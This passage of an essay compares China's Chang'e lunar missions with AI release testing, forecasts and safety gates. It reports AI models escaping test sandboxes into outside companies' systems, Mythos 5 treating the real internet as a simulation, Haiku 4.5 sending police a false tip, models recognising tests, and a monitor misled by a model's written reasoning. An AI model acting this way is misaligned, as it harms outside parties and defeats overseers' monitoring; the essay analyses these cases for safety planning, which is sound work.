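Regulators have moved more slowly. Since 2 August, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the law, which applies to models on sale, exempts the tests in which these models did damage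 because they count as research.

Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites. CPO Magazine describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down an AI company's operations after an incident that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or if an AI system resisted human attempts to stop it. None of the 2026 test incidents is known to have come near the death or damage threshold. Thresholds that high would do little to make companies act on small warnings.

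### Who bears the cost of a failed test

If Chang'e 5-T1's capsule had burned up in 2014, China would have lost its own capsule and learned about heat shields. In the AI incidents, much of the harm fell on companies that had not agreed to take part in the tests and, in several cases, did not know about the incidents.

Rocket launches also endanger people on the ground. In 1996 a Long March 3B, the type of rocket that later carried Chang'e 3, crashed near the Xichang launch site and killed six people by the official count. But a launch team knows roughly where a failed rocket could fall and can move people out of the way. Anthropic could not have warned the company attacked by Opus 4.7, because nobody had foreseen that the model would search for it.

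AI developers therefore need to verify their containment before they rely on it, as the Chang'e planners tested Queqiao's radio link before launching the lander that would depend on it. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the first exercise. That check would not have been enough for OpenAI, because its models found routes the company did not know existed.

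### Why a passed test proves less

Unlike a spacecraft, an AI model may act differently depending on how it interprets its task or surroundings. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of how the model behaves in surroundings that look similar to it, but the developer has to guess which ones do.

Researchers had mostly worried that models would recognise a test and behave better than usual. Before releasing Haiku 4.5, the model that later wrote to the police, Anthropic tested it in scenarios where it could commit blackmail and other crimes. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency, and chose not to report them in full.

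Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake of taking the real world for a test, and it behaved worse. The error can go in either direction, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that every model is a little more dangerous than its score.

Anthropic tried to recreate the incidents on a simulated internet, using exercises that the models could solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore could not show whether they would never do so on the real internet or would convince themselves that it was simulated too.

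Suppose a model does harm in 30% of the tasks of this kind that it takes for simulations, and in none that it takes for real. If it mistakes 1% of the real tasks for simulations, it will do harm in 0.3% of them. If it mistakes half of them, it will do harm in 15%. A simulated test can measure the 30% rate, but it can't directly measure how often the model mistakes real tasks for simulations, because the test contains no real tasks.

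Testers could get a better estimate by using the real internet, but a failure there can hurt someone. When Anthropic cut its tests off from the internet in October, it made them safer and probably less realistic. It can build more convincing simulations, but its own attempts were sometimes recognizable as simulations, for instance when AI-written messages from supposed humans read like AI writing. By contrast, the Chang'e 5-T1 capsule went through the real atmosphere with hardly any risk to other people.

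Anthropic has added the 2026 incidents to its tests, which will help with those particular situations. The company admits that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, and that other gaps probably remain. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. That is plausible for the hacking, but the false murder tip came from a task that involved no attack.

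Monitoring during use can catch some of what the tests miss, provided the model can't mislead the monitor. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, a Claude model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

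## Physical limits and public schedules

Engineers can calculate the most a lunar probe could land on the Moon before anyone builds it. AI developers have no such formula for what a model will be able to do, and the models that broke into real systems in 2026 surprised the people testing them. China also publishes plans for its lunar missions years before they fly. These differences are easy to exaggerate, though, because AI development also has physical limits, and the lunar plans have changed more than a reader would guess from the mission numbers.

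### How much can a lander land?

A rocket engine pushes a craft one way by throwing exhaust the other way. A craft with more propellant can change its speed by more, but it is also heavier, so much of the extra propellant goes into moving propellant. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the resulting formula in 1903:

Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the change in speed, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the craft's mass before and after the burn, and ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranged to give the mass that is left, the formula becomes

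*m*₁ = *m*₀ × e^(−Δ*v*/*u*)

Chang'e 3 had a mass of 3,780 kg at launch, and its main engine expelled exhaust at about 3 km per second. A craft coming from the Earth passes 100 km above the Moon at roughly 2.4 km per second, and a circular orbit at that height requires 1.6 km per second, so the first burn had to remove about 0.8 km per second. The lander then had to lower one side of its orbit to 15 km, where it would be moving at 1.7 km per second, and lose all of that speed before landing.

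| Step | Change in speed | Mass left |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the rocket | – | 3,780 kg |
| Braking into a 100 km orbit | 0.8 km/s | 2,900 kg |
| Lowering one side to 15 km | 0.02 km/s | 2,880 kg |
| Losing the remaining speed | 1.7 km/s | 1,630 kg |

The reported landed mass is only about 1,200 kg. Gravity explains much of the gap. The descent took more than 11 minutes, during which the engine had to hold the lander up as well as slow it, but the table treats the stop as instant. The engine had to provide little upward thrust at first, while the lander was moving sideways almost fast enough to stay in orbit, and more as it slowed.

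The actual descent burned about half the craft's mass. By the formula, halving the mass changes the speed by 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1 km per second, so gravity, hovering and steering added roughly 0.4 km per second to the 1.7. This lowers the estimate to about 1,440 kg. The 1,200 kg figure probably excludes the rover, which weighed about 140 kg. Course corrections, propellant left in the tanks and rounding could account for the other 100 kg.

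This estimate uses one formula and a few rounded numbers, yet it comes close to the real figure. No amount of skill could have raised the 1,630 kg limit with that engine and launch mass. Even liquid hydrogen and oxygen, about the best propellants in ordinary use, with an exhaust speed of around 4.4 km per second, would raise the estimate by only a little over a third, from 1,440 kg to about 1,950 kg. The higher figure does not allow for the bulky tanks that hydrogen needs.

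### Why Chang'e 5 needed a bigger rocket

For a sample return, these ratios multiply. An ascender needs a mass of about 1.9 kg at lift-off for each kilogram it puts into lunar orbit. Landing that 1.9 kg requires twice as much mass at the start of the descent, and braking into lunar orbit beforehand adds about 30% more. Each kilogram of ascender that met the orbiter therefore required about 5 kg to arrive at the Moon. The orbiter also had to carry enough propellant to take the capsule home.

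Chang'e 5 weighed 8,200 kg, 2.2 times as much as Chang'e 3, which had flown on a Long March 3B. Engineers can often trim a few per cent from a spacecraft's mass, but they could not have removed the difference of more than four tonnes. Unless they split the mission between several launches and joined the pieces in orbit, they needed the Long March 5, and they knew this long before the rocket failed in 2017.

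### The limits on AI

The amount of calculation in a training run depends on the number of chips, how fast they work, how much of that speed the developer uses, and how long the run lasts. A developer that uses 40% of the capacity of 100,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, will perform about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the building needs 140 megawatts throughout the run.

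A developer that wants ten times as much computation in the same 90 days needs roughly ten times as many chips of that kind and ten times the power. Getting either takes time, so physical limits do slow developers down, and the claim that AI is not physically bounded is wrong if it means otherwise.

But these limits apply to what goes into a model. The link between computing and ability is much looser than the link between propellant and speed, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training methods. In November 2025 OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year in recent years. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 63 cents in two. By comparison, switching to the best ordinary rocket propellants would have given Chang'e 3 a one-time gain of about a third.

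The 40-fold figure is a company's rough estimate about the price of using AI, which cheaper chips and smaller models also bring down, so it doesn't mean that the best models become 40 times as capable each year. It still means that a cap on computing would weaken over time, because developers could do more within it.

A developer can also make a trained model more capable, for instance by giving it tools or more time to reason, whereas a probe can't get a stronger engine after launch. Controllers did find new uses for Chang'e 2 after its main mission, but they could calculate from its remaining propellant which trips were possible.

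There may be a physical limit to how much intelligence a given amount of computing can produce, but nobody knows where it is. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that current AI is far from that limit.

### Has AI progress sped up?

Developers who can't calculate a future model's abilities can still extend the trend from past models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to examine whether that trend had become steeper.

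| Measure | What it covers | Clear acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined into one score | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Length of task that a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Several sets of mathematics problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

For the time horizon, the researchers used the logarithm, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which rises towards infinity as the date approaches *t*₀.

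A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data it had not seen. The researchers fitted the curve to results up to a certain date, measured the error in its predictions, then added the next result and repeated the process. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only major releases, and checked whether dropping a single result changed which curve ranked first.

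The pair of lines best fit the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

The evidence that progress sped up is good, but it comes mostly from programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have improved as quickly. The fourth measure doesn't resolve this, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

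A more serious weakness for anyone planning a gate is that a forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have drawn the second of the winning curve's two lines, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until that September. Testing on unseen data stops researchers from adjusting a curve's numbers with hindsight, but they still chose its shape in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had mattered.

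In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The first date is before the first reasoning model and the second is after it, so either the dates are imprecise or reasoning models are not the whole explanation. The best score in Epoch's table also rose unevenly, by less than a point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by almost 16 points in the ten months to OpenAI's o1. Growth in the first year may have been somewhat faster than it appears, since GPT-4's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 133.

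Small differences between curves also grow. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, METR's minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, and compare two assumptions about how fast the horizon doubles:

| | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 29 hours | About 570 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 45 hours | About 8,200 hours |

After six months, both models could do roughly a working week's work or less. After three years, one could do about 14 weeks' work and the other about four years' work. Such forecasts may be good enough for preparing the next model's safeguards, but they are not much use for fixing a sequence of steps as far ahead as the Chang'e planners did.

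### Chang'e 6 flies before Chang'e 7

In January 2022 Wu Yanhua, deputy director of the China National Space Administration, described the next three missions. According to Xinhua's *China plans missions to moon's south pole* (2022), Chang'e 7 would go to the south pole first, Chang'e 6 would then bring back samples from there, and Chang'e 8 would come last, as a step towards a research station.

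Chang'e 6 flew before Chang'e 7, in May 2024, and went to the far side. Much of its hardware already existed because it was Chang'e 5's backup, whereas Chang'e 7 needed new machines such as a hopping probe. That may be why the planners changed the order. Chang'e 8 also has a loose date, which CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, put at around 2028 or 2029 in an April 2026 report.

The published plan was therefore wrong about which mission would go next and where Chang'e 6 would land, but right about what Chang'e 6 could do. The probe was essentially the same as Chang'e 5, and it collected 1,935 grams of soil, about 200 grams more than Chang'e 5 had. Like Chang'e 4, it needed a relay satellite, so China launched Queqiao-2 about six weeks before the probe.

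China usually announces the year or half-year of a launch in advance, but not the day, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Launch of China's Chang'e-7 Robotic Lunar Mission* (2026). Outsiders work out the likely day from notices warning aircraft to avoid the area. For Chang'e 7, they found such a notice about five weeks before the launch was due.

### Why Chang'e 7 must wait until 2027

The China Manned Space Agency gave no cause or new date when it called off the August launch. Its spokesperson discussed the lunar programme on 24 November, but Xinhua's report covered the crewed missions and did not mention Chang'e 7.

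The probe depends on sunlight, which makes the long wait easier to explain than the decision not to launch in August. Near the pole, the Sun stays close to the horizon, so some high ground has light for more than 80% of the year while nearby crater floors never get any. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, arriving late in the season would cause the probe trouble with both power and navigation.

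The probe also can't land as soon as it gets there. China in Space's *Chang'e 7's Long Route From Wenchang to the Moon's South Pole* describes a flight of five or six days, followed by about 90 days in lunar orbit. Jack C. (2026), in *Chang'e 7 Moon Mission Delayed by One Month*, lists the later launch opportunities, which last about a week each. He also cites a study by Chinese researchers of when the landing area has enough light. Allowing 96 days between launch and landing gives the following dates:

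| Launch | Landing | Light at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2026 | Late November | Among the best |
| Late September | Late December | Among the best, but soon declining |
| Mid-October | Mid-January 2027 | Declining |
| Mid-November | Mid-February | Near the end of the season |
| Early December to early March | March to June | Sun too low |
| End of March 2027 | Early July | Improving |
| End of April | Early August | Improving |

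A lander that arrived in late November would have had about 14 weeks before the Sun sank too low, which is close to CCTV's estimate of 100 good days a year. A one-month delay would have shortened that time by about a third. The planners could have accepted the shorter season, and Jack C. reports that Chinese officials told their foreign partners on 23 August to expect a delay of about a month. The agency ruled out the rest of the year that evening. It has not said why, but the shorter season is a plausible reason.

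The dates also cast doubt on a rumour about the next attempt. The Next Web's *China called off its ice-hunting Moon shot a day before launch* repeats social media speculation about a launch in February or March. A probe launched in February would land in May, when the site is too dark, unless the planners changed how long it stays in orbit. A launch at the end of March would work, which agrees better with what Wattles and McCarthy report in *China postpones launch of unprecedented water-hunting moon mission amid space race*. They write that Wiphu Rujopakarn, whose Thai institute has an instrument on board and who heard from the Chinese team, expected a launch in spring or mid-summer.

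### Was it the typhoon?

Storm Narra was circling near Hainan when the agency made its announcement. Wiphu thought weather, particularly high-altitude winds, was the main cause, though he did not rule out others. He is the best placed to know of those who have spoken publicly, but he was giving his impression of a decision other people made.

Weather alone is a weaker explanation for the decision if the August window stayed open after the storm was expected to pass. Jack C. says the window closed on 25 August, while the storm was still in the area. The notice to aircraft ran until 31 August, well after forecasters expected the storm to move on. But aviation notices often include spare days, so the earlier date may well be right.

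The rocket is another possible cause. A Long March 7A had failed about two weeks earlier, and its boosters use the same YF-100 engines as the Long March 5's boosters. The newsletter Moon Monday immediately said the failure could delay Chang'e 7 by several weeks. In 2017 China had grounded Chang'e 5 because of a fault in a different engine. But crews moved Chang'e 7 to the launch pad after the Long March 7A failure, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had serious doubts about the engines. The Next Web reports that the space journalist Eric Berger considered an engine problem unlikely for that reason.

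Weather is therefore the most likely cause of the missed launch, and the polar light is a well-supported reason for the length of the wait. Only the light helps with planning other missions, because anyone can calculate it years ahead. The researchers whom Jack C. cites had calculated suitable landing periods up to 2034.

### OpenAI's dates

OpenAI has also published dates. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company had set internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might completely fail to meet them. The next month, OpenAI predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and, with less certainty, of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

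OpenAI's prediction that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 was much too cautious. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Credit for the method is disputed, but in mathematics at least, the significant discoveries that OpenAI expected from 2028 arrived about two years early.

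The research intern goal is harder to judge. September 2026 has passed, but Altman did not attach a test to the goal, and human interns range from those who need constant help to those who write a good paper. A system that can solve a famous problem might still be poor at choosing which experiment to run next. In November 2025, OpenAI described its systems as "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", without explaining what it was measuring. The company could reasonably claim to have met the goal and an outsider could reasonably disagree, whereas anyone can check whether a probe launched in a given month.

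OpenAI also expected that systems would "soon" be able to do tasks that take a person days or weeks. Within six months, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or about two working days. That supports the lower end of the prediction, if succeeding half the time counts as being able to do a task.

### A date, a forecast and a specification

People who discuss schedules often run together three different kinds of statement about the future:

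| Statement | Lunar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| "We will launch it then" | Chang'e 7 in the second half of 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 |
| "Something will be able to do this by then" | China will land astronauts by 2030 | AI will make very small discoveries in 2026 |
| "This system will be able to do this and no more" | Chang'e 3 can land at most 1,630 kg | No reliable equivalent |

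Space agencies are not obviously better than AI companies at keeping to announced dates, which are statements of intent. China and OpenAI both missed dates they had announced, in each case because they decided to hold something back.

An ability can arrive earlier or later than forecast. A space agency rarely reaches a goal years early, because people have to design, build and test every part of the machine it needs. An AI developer can reach one early by training a model that turns out better than expected. If the developer expected a dangerous ability in 2028 and scheduled its safeguards for the same year, the ability could arrive before the safeguards are ready.

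The third kind of statement matters most for a safety gate, because the gate depends on what a particular system can't do. Chang'e 7's designers can describe its abilities before it flies. The mission's design paper, *Mission Analysis and Spacecraft Design of Chang'E-7*, lists the new techniques the mission requires, including precise landing on rough terrain, flight across the surface and collecting icy samples. Some of them may fail. The Yutu rover and the Long March 5 did less than their designers intended, but there was never a risk that Yutu would turn out to have an ability it wasn't designed for, such as flight.

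An AI developer can often predict a model's perplexity from the size, training data and amount of computing it chooses, but perplexity doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do. Anthropic learned how far Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend only once it had a model to test. Frequent tests during training can make such surprises smaller, but only if the developer bases each step on the latest result and is willing to abandon the release date.

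## What the cases share and where they differ

China's lunar planners and the AI developers all ran tests before taking a bigger step, but few announced what result would make them stop. The table compares the cases and adds the cancelled launch of Chang'e 7. "None known" means no condition for stopping is public, though the people in charge may have had one.

| Case | What the test covered | Condition for going on | Who decided | What happened on failure | Who bore the loss |
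|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang'e 2, before the Chang'e 3 landing | Route, braking at the Moon, low orbit | None known | Programme officials | It did not fail | Nobody |
| Long March 5, before Chang'e 5 | The repaired engine | A successful third flight | SASTIND, presumably | After the second rocket failed, Chang'e 5 waited | China's space programme |
| Chang'e 7 | Readiness for launch | "Launch conditions", with no public details | China Manned Space Agency, presumably | The launch moved to 2027 at the earliest | China and its foreign partners, in lost time |
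| GPT-2 | Quality, misuse and detection of its text | None known | OpenAI | The detector fell short, but the release went ahead | Researchers who had to wait |
| Claude Opus 4, under Anthropic's policy | Help with biological weapons | Stronger safeguards unless the model was clearly below a published threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it added safeguards | Anthropic, and users with harmless questions that the safeguards blocked |
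| Claude Mythos Preview | Ability to attack software | Strong enough safeguards, with no public standard known | Anthropic | Only selected organisations got access | Customers who had to wait |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty and staying within assigned tasks | OpenAI's own bar, with no public version known | OpenAI | No release | OpenAI and its customers |
| The hacking tests of 2026 | Ability to attack software | None known for starting a test | Developers and outside testers | Models entered real systems | Mostly outside companies |

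In almost every case, the organisation that wanted to go ahead also decided whether it could. The US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, but only after Anthropic had released it to the public. Chang'e is no better as a model of independent oversight, because China's space officials judged their own rockets, though they also risked losing their own spacecraft.

The hold on Chang'e 5 was also the only one that depended on an event outsiders could check. European rules now set a weaker requirement for AI companies. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a company must report its reasons for going ahead with a deployment. This is useful, but a company can write its reasons after seeing the test results. Announcing a condition beforehand leaves it less freedom to choose a reason that fits the results.

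### An argument from the Moon to AI

Someone who considers Chang'e a good precedent could argue as follows:

1. Small steps expose faults cheaply.
2. Results from one step carry over to the next.
3. The operator can wait until it has dealt with a fault.
4. Therefore, AI should advance by tested steps.

The conclusion also holds only if the faults would do more harm than the delay. This is easy to accept for a lunar probe, which can study the Moon just as well a year later. But when an AI developer waits, people go without any good the model would do. While Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, for example, most security teams could not use it to find flaws in their own software.

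### Small steps expose faults cheaply

Chang'e 2 supports this premise well, because China used a spare orbiter to test most of the steps that come before a landing, without putting a lander at risk. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) reports two planning rules that serve the same purpose, as described by Wang Xiang, one of the designers of China's crewed lunar programme. The planners use the space station to try out lunar-orbit tasks near the Earth whenever possible, and they try to fly every crewed mission without a crew first.

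A test can still be expensive. China lost a large satellite on the second Long March 5. NASA accepted more frequent losses when it began paying companies to deliver cargo to the Moon, an approach it called "shots on goal". Only one of the first four missions fully succeeded, according to Foust's *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (2026). Two landers toppled over, and another never attempted a landing. A high failure rate is tolerable only while nothing important depends on the next attempt, and NASA now wants a better record because it plans to rely on such landers for a Moon base.

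AI developers can run thousands of tests for much less than a rocket costs. But some of the faults in 2026 harmed outsiders, and a small trial may miss a rare danger.

A developer should choose its release steps to limit the damage a fault can do. It could begin with a model that has no tools, add tools in a sandbox it has thoroughly checked, and let the model act on real systems only later, under supervision. To find rare weaknesses, it can pay people to attack the safeguards instead of waiting for ordinary users to find them by accident. These measures work best against dangers that somebody has thought of. Anthropic had not thought to forbid filling in forms when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip.

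Engineers who want to put AI in control of spacecraft face a harder version of the problem, which *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls a "trust gap". People won't test the systems extensively until they trust them, but they have no grounds for trust without extensive tests. Early experiments have let AI control which way a satellite points but not where it flies. A pointing mistake can interrupt the satellite's power or communications, but engineers can manage those risks more easily than the risks of a wrong course. AI developers could likewise give a new model its first real work where people can quickly undo its mistakes.

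### Results carry over to the next step

If a capsule survives re-entry, that is good evidence that a similar capsule on the same path will too. Chang'e 3's landing was weaker evidence about Chang'e 4, because the landing area was different, among other changes. The programme's chief engineer, Wu Weiren, told Zhao and Wang that Chang'e 4 had to land in an area one-eighth the size of Chang'e 3's. But the engineers knew what they had changed, so they could work out which earlier results still applied.

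AI developers find it much harder than spacecraft engineers to tell what has stayed the same from one version to the next. Training can alter billions of weights at once, and nobody can inspect them and list the abilities that haven't changed. A test of one model is therefore only a rough guide to the next, particularly if the next is much more capable.

AI developers can keep some safeguards in place when they move to a new model. A sandbox that contained one model is a tested starting point for its successor, and Anthropic tried its classifiers on an older model before relying on them for Claude Opus 4. Smaller gaps between models should also help. These are good reasons to move in steps, but developers still have to test the old safeguards against the new model, which may be better at getting round them.

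Hobbs and colleagues make testing more realistic in phases and set criteria for moving on from each one, rather than assuming that results carry over. The AI first controls a simulated spacecraft. It then runs on the processor that will fly, still connected to a simulation, and after that it works with real sensors and motors. Robots or low-friction platforms can then reproduce the spacecraft's movements before the AI goes into orbit. If the AI succeeds in one phase and fails in the next, the engineers learn what their simulation lacked, and they can improve it and retrain the AI.

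The method is a closer match for AI release than Chang'e is, because it deals with systems that people train instead of designing part by part. But the networks are tiny, and Hobbs and colleagues describe typical ones as having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each. The largest of these has about 1.3 million weights between its hidden layers (5 × 512 × 512), roughly a hundredth of the number in the smallest GPT-2. Once trained, such a network also always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question in different ways.

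Even for these small networks, Hobbs and colleagues want safeguards to continue in flight. One system would monitor for signs that the AI was about to perform badly, and another would step in if the AI approached a hard limit. A much larger model needs at least as much monitoring after release, even if it did well in testing.

### The same result can open one gate and close another

If China's crewed lander does better than expected in its uncrewed test, the planners will be more willing to put astronauts on board. When Claude Mythos Preview did better than expected at attacking software, Anthropic kept it from the public. The two kinds of gate require opposite responses to a display of ability:

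| Result of the test | Readiness gate | Safety gate for a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task | Go ahead | Stop, or add safeguards |
| The system cannot do the task | Stop and improve it | Go ahead, if the testers tried hard enough |

Much of the difficulty comes from the condition in the last cell. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testers have a 23% chance of seeing at least one success in five attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A lander that worked 5% of the time would be useless, but a model with the same success rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. It would be less useful if the attacker could not tell which attempt had worked, as might happen with a long set of laboratory instructions.

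The people who run the gates also have different incentives. A harder landing test may help lunar engineers find a weakness in time to repair it, but an AI developer that sets harder tests of its model's weapons-related capabilities is more likely to delay its own product.

Evidence of readiness also lasts longer in the lunar programme than in AI. After Chang'e 3, China knew how to land on the Moon and could build on that knowledge for more than a decade. Evidence that a model lacks an ability may no longer hold once the developer trains a successor, or once a user gives the same model a better tool.

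A defender of the Chang'e comparison can reply that success is the desired result in many safety tests, such as tests of whether a classifier blocks dangerous requests or a model stays within its assigned tasks. The comparison would be much stronger if developers based their safety gates on such tests.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for frontier AI for tending to rest on the developer's failure to find a problem just before release. They recommend relying more on decisions made earlier in development. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes fail to crash. An AI developer could similarly change a model's training to limit what it learns about weapons, instead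 of relying on a test at the end.

A last-minute test is not enough, but AI developers know less than aircraft engineers about the effects of their design choices. Anthropic, for example, could not show in its tests that leaving the impossible tasks out of Claude Mythos 5's training made a difference. Developers should record and justify such decisions, but they don't yet have an equivalent of the tables of metal strengths that aircraft engineers use.

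### The operator can wait

Wu told Zhao and Wang that more than 1,000 organisations have contributed to the Chang'e programme. The state can still hold back a mission for all of them. Far fewer companies build frontier models, but nobody can hold back all their models at once. A government can restrict companies in its own country, as the United States briefly did with Fable 5, but developers elsewhere can continue.

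Some of those developers let anyone download their models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models take to catch up with closed ones by finding, for each, the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, but the newer Fable 5.2 was well ahead of both.

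The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no downloadable model overtook Kimi. The 64-day figure matters more to a developer deciding how long a restriction will be useful, because from 4 November anyone could download a model that did as well as Fable 5.1 on this index, and Anthropic could not monitor or stop them.

Estimates of the lag vary with the measure. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and might prefer a smaller gap, so its figure is unlikely to exaggerate the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, where early access for defenders is most useful.

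China grounded the Long March 5 for 908 days, nearly ten times Raschka's 93. If a developer held a model back for that long, people could probably already download what the delay was meant to protect them from. Even a careful study could take too long, as the half-year wait for the results of the novices' laboratory trial suggests.

Developers have somewhat more time than these figures suggest. Raschka counts only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that starts testing as soon as it has trained a model can use those extra weeks. The lag might also lengthen if the leaders released less, because rivals can train their models on a released model's answers. Even a few months can be useful, as when Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox while Claude Mythos Preview was restricted.

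An AI developer acting alone can wait, but usually for months rather than years. A longer wait would require rivals to hold back too, including those that publish their model weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against one.

### China is in a race too

One objection is that China also has a rival. In Scientific American's *NASA Needs a ‘Lunar Marathon’ to Match China on the Moon*, NASA's former head of science, Thomas Zurbuchen, warned that the United States was losing a new race to the Moon, partly because China's missions had progressed so steadily. There are few good landing sites near the south pole, and the first country to arrive may have a say in who uses them.

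NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, thought the delay to Chang'e 7 helped the United States, which he said "may have dodged a bullet", Foust reports, because the probe might have denied others access to some of the most interesting places. China therefore gave up a possible advantage when it called off the launch. We don't know how hard the choice was, because China has not disclosed the official cause and lighting conditions at the pole may have left it little alternative. American competition was also slower than planned, since NASA had hoped for up to four robotic landings in 2026 but none of the landers had launched by late October.

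The schedule for the crewed landing is better evidence that China will accept a delay for testing. *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Smith, 2026) lists three uncrewed flights: one of the crew capsule around the Earth in 2027, a test landing in 2028, and a rehearsal of the whole mission in 2029. Astronauts would follow in 2030. NASA aims to land its own astronauts in 2028, a year before China's last rehearsal. Chinese planners may doubt that NASA will meet that date, since its original target was 2024.

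The United States flew four crewed test flights before the first Apollo landing, but China does not seem to plan any. Perhaps its planners think they will learn enough from the uncrewed flights, or perhaps they are skipping a step because of the race to the Moon.

The objection shows that China can feel competitive pressure and still keep to its tests. Competition increases the disadvantage of waiting in both races, but in AI it also reduces how much safety waiting provides. If NASA lands first, China loses prestige and perhaps a good site, but the extra tests still make its own astronauts safer. An AI developer's extra tests can't protect the public from a similar model that someone else releases, as the two students did with their copy of GPT-2.

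### Earlier lessons from flight

In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor also draws lessons for AI from flight. His example is military flight testing, where he worked before joining the US Space Force. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, heights and other conditions in which it can fly safely. Test pilots begin well inside it. They drive the plane along the ground, then make a short flight around the airfield, then gradually try more demanding conditions. Their findings set the limits for ordinary pilots.

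Flight testing fits AI better than Chang'e does in two ways. After testing, a developer can allow a model for some uses and not others, as Anthropic does with its Fable and Mythos versions, instead of making a single decision to go or stop. Flight testers also look for the conditions in which an aircraft becomes dangerous, which is closer to the purpose of a safety gate than a test landing is. O'Connor adds that aviation standards cover how an aircraft behaves with a pilot at the controls, and AI tests should likewise include the people using the model.

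He admits that an AI system's envelope is harder to map. It has many more dimensions, it can change as the system learns, and the same input may produce different outputs. Test results are also weaker evidence about the conditions between them. If an aircraft flies well at 400 and 500 km an hour, it will probably fly well at 450, but a chatbot that refuses two versions of a request may answer a third. And most pilots want to stay inside the limits, whereas some AI users deliberately try to get outside them.

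The essay *Moonshot Safety: What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* describes Apollo as a programme in which each mission had to meet defined criteria before the next could fly, and separate organisations designed and tested the equipment. Chang'e offers less on both points, because there is little evidence of formal gates between its missions and little in its public record about independent testing.

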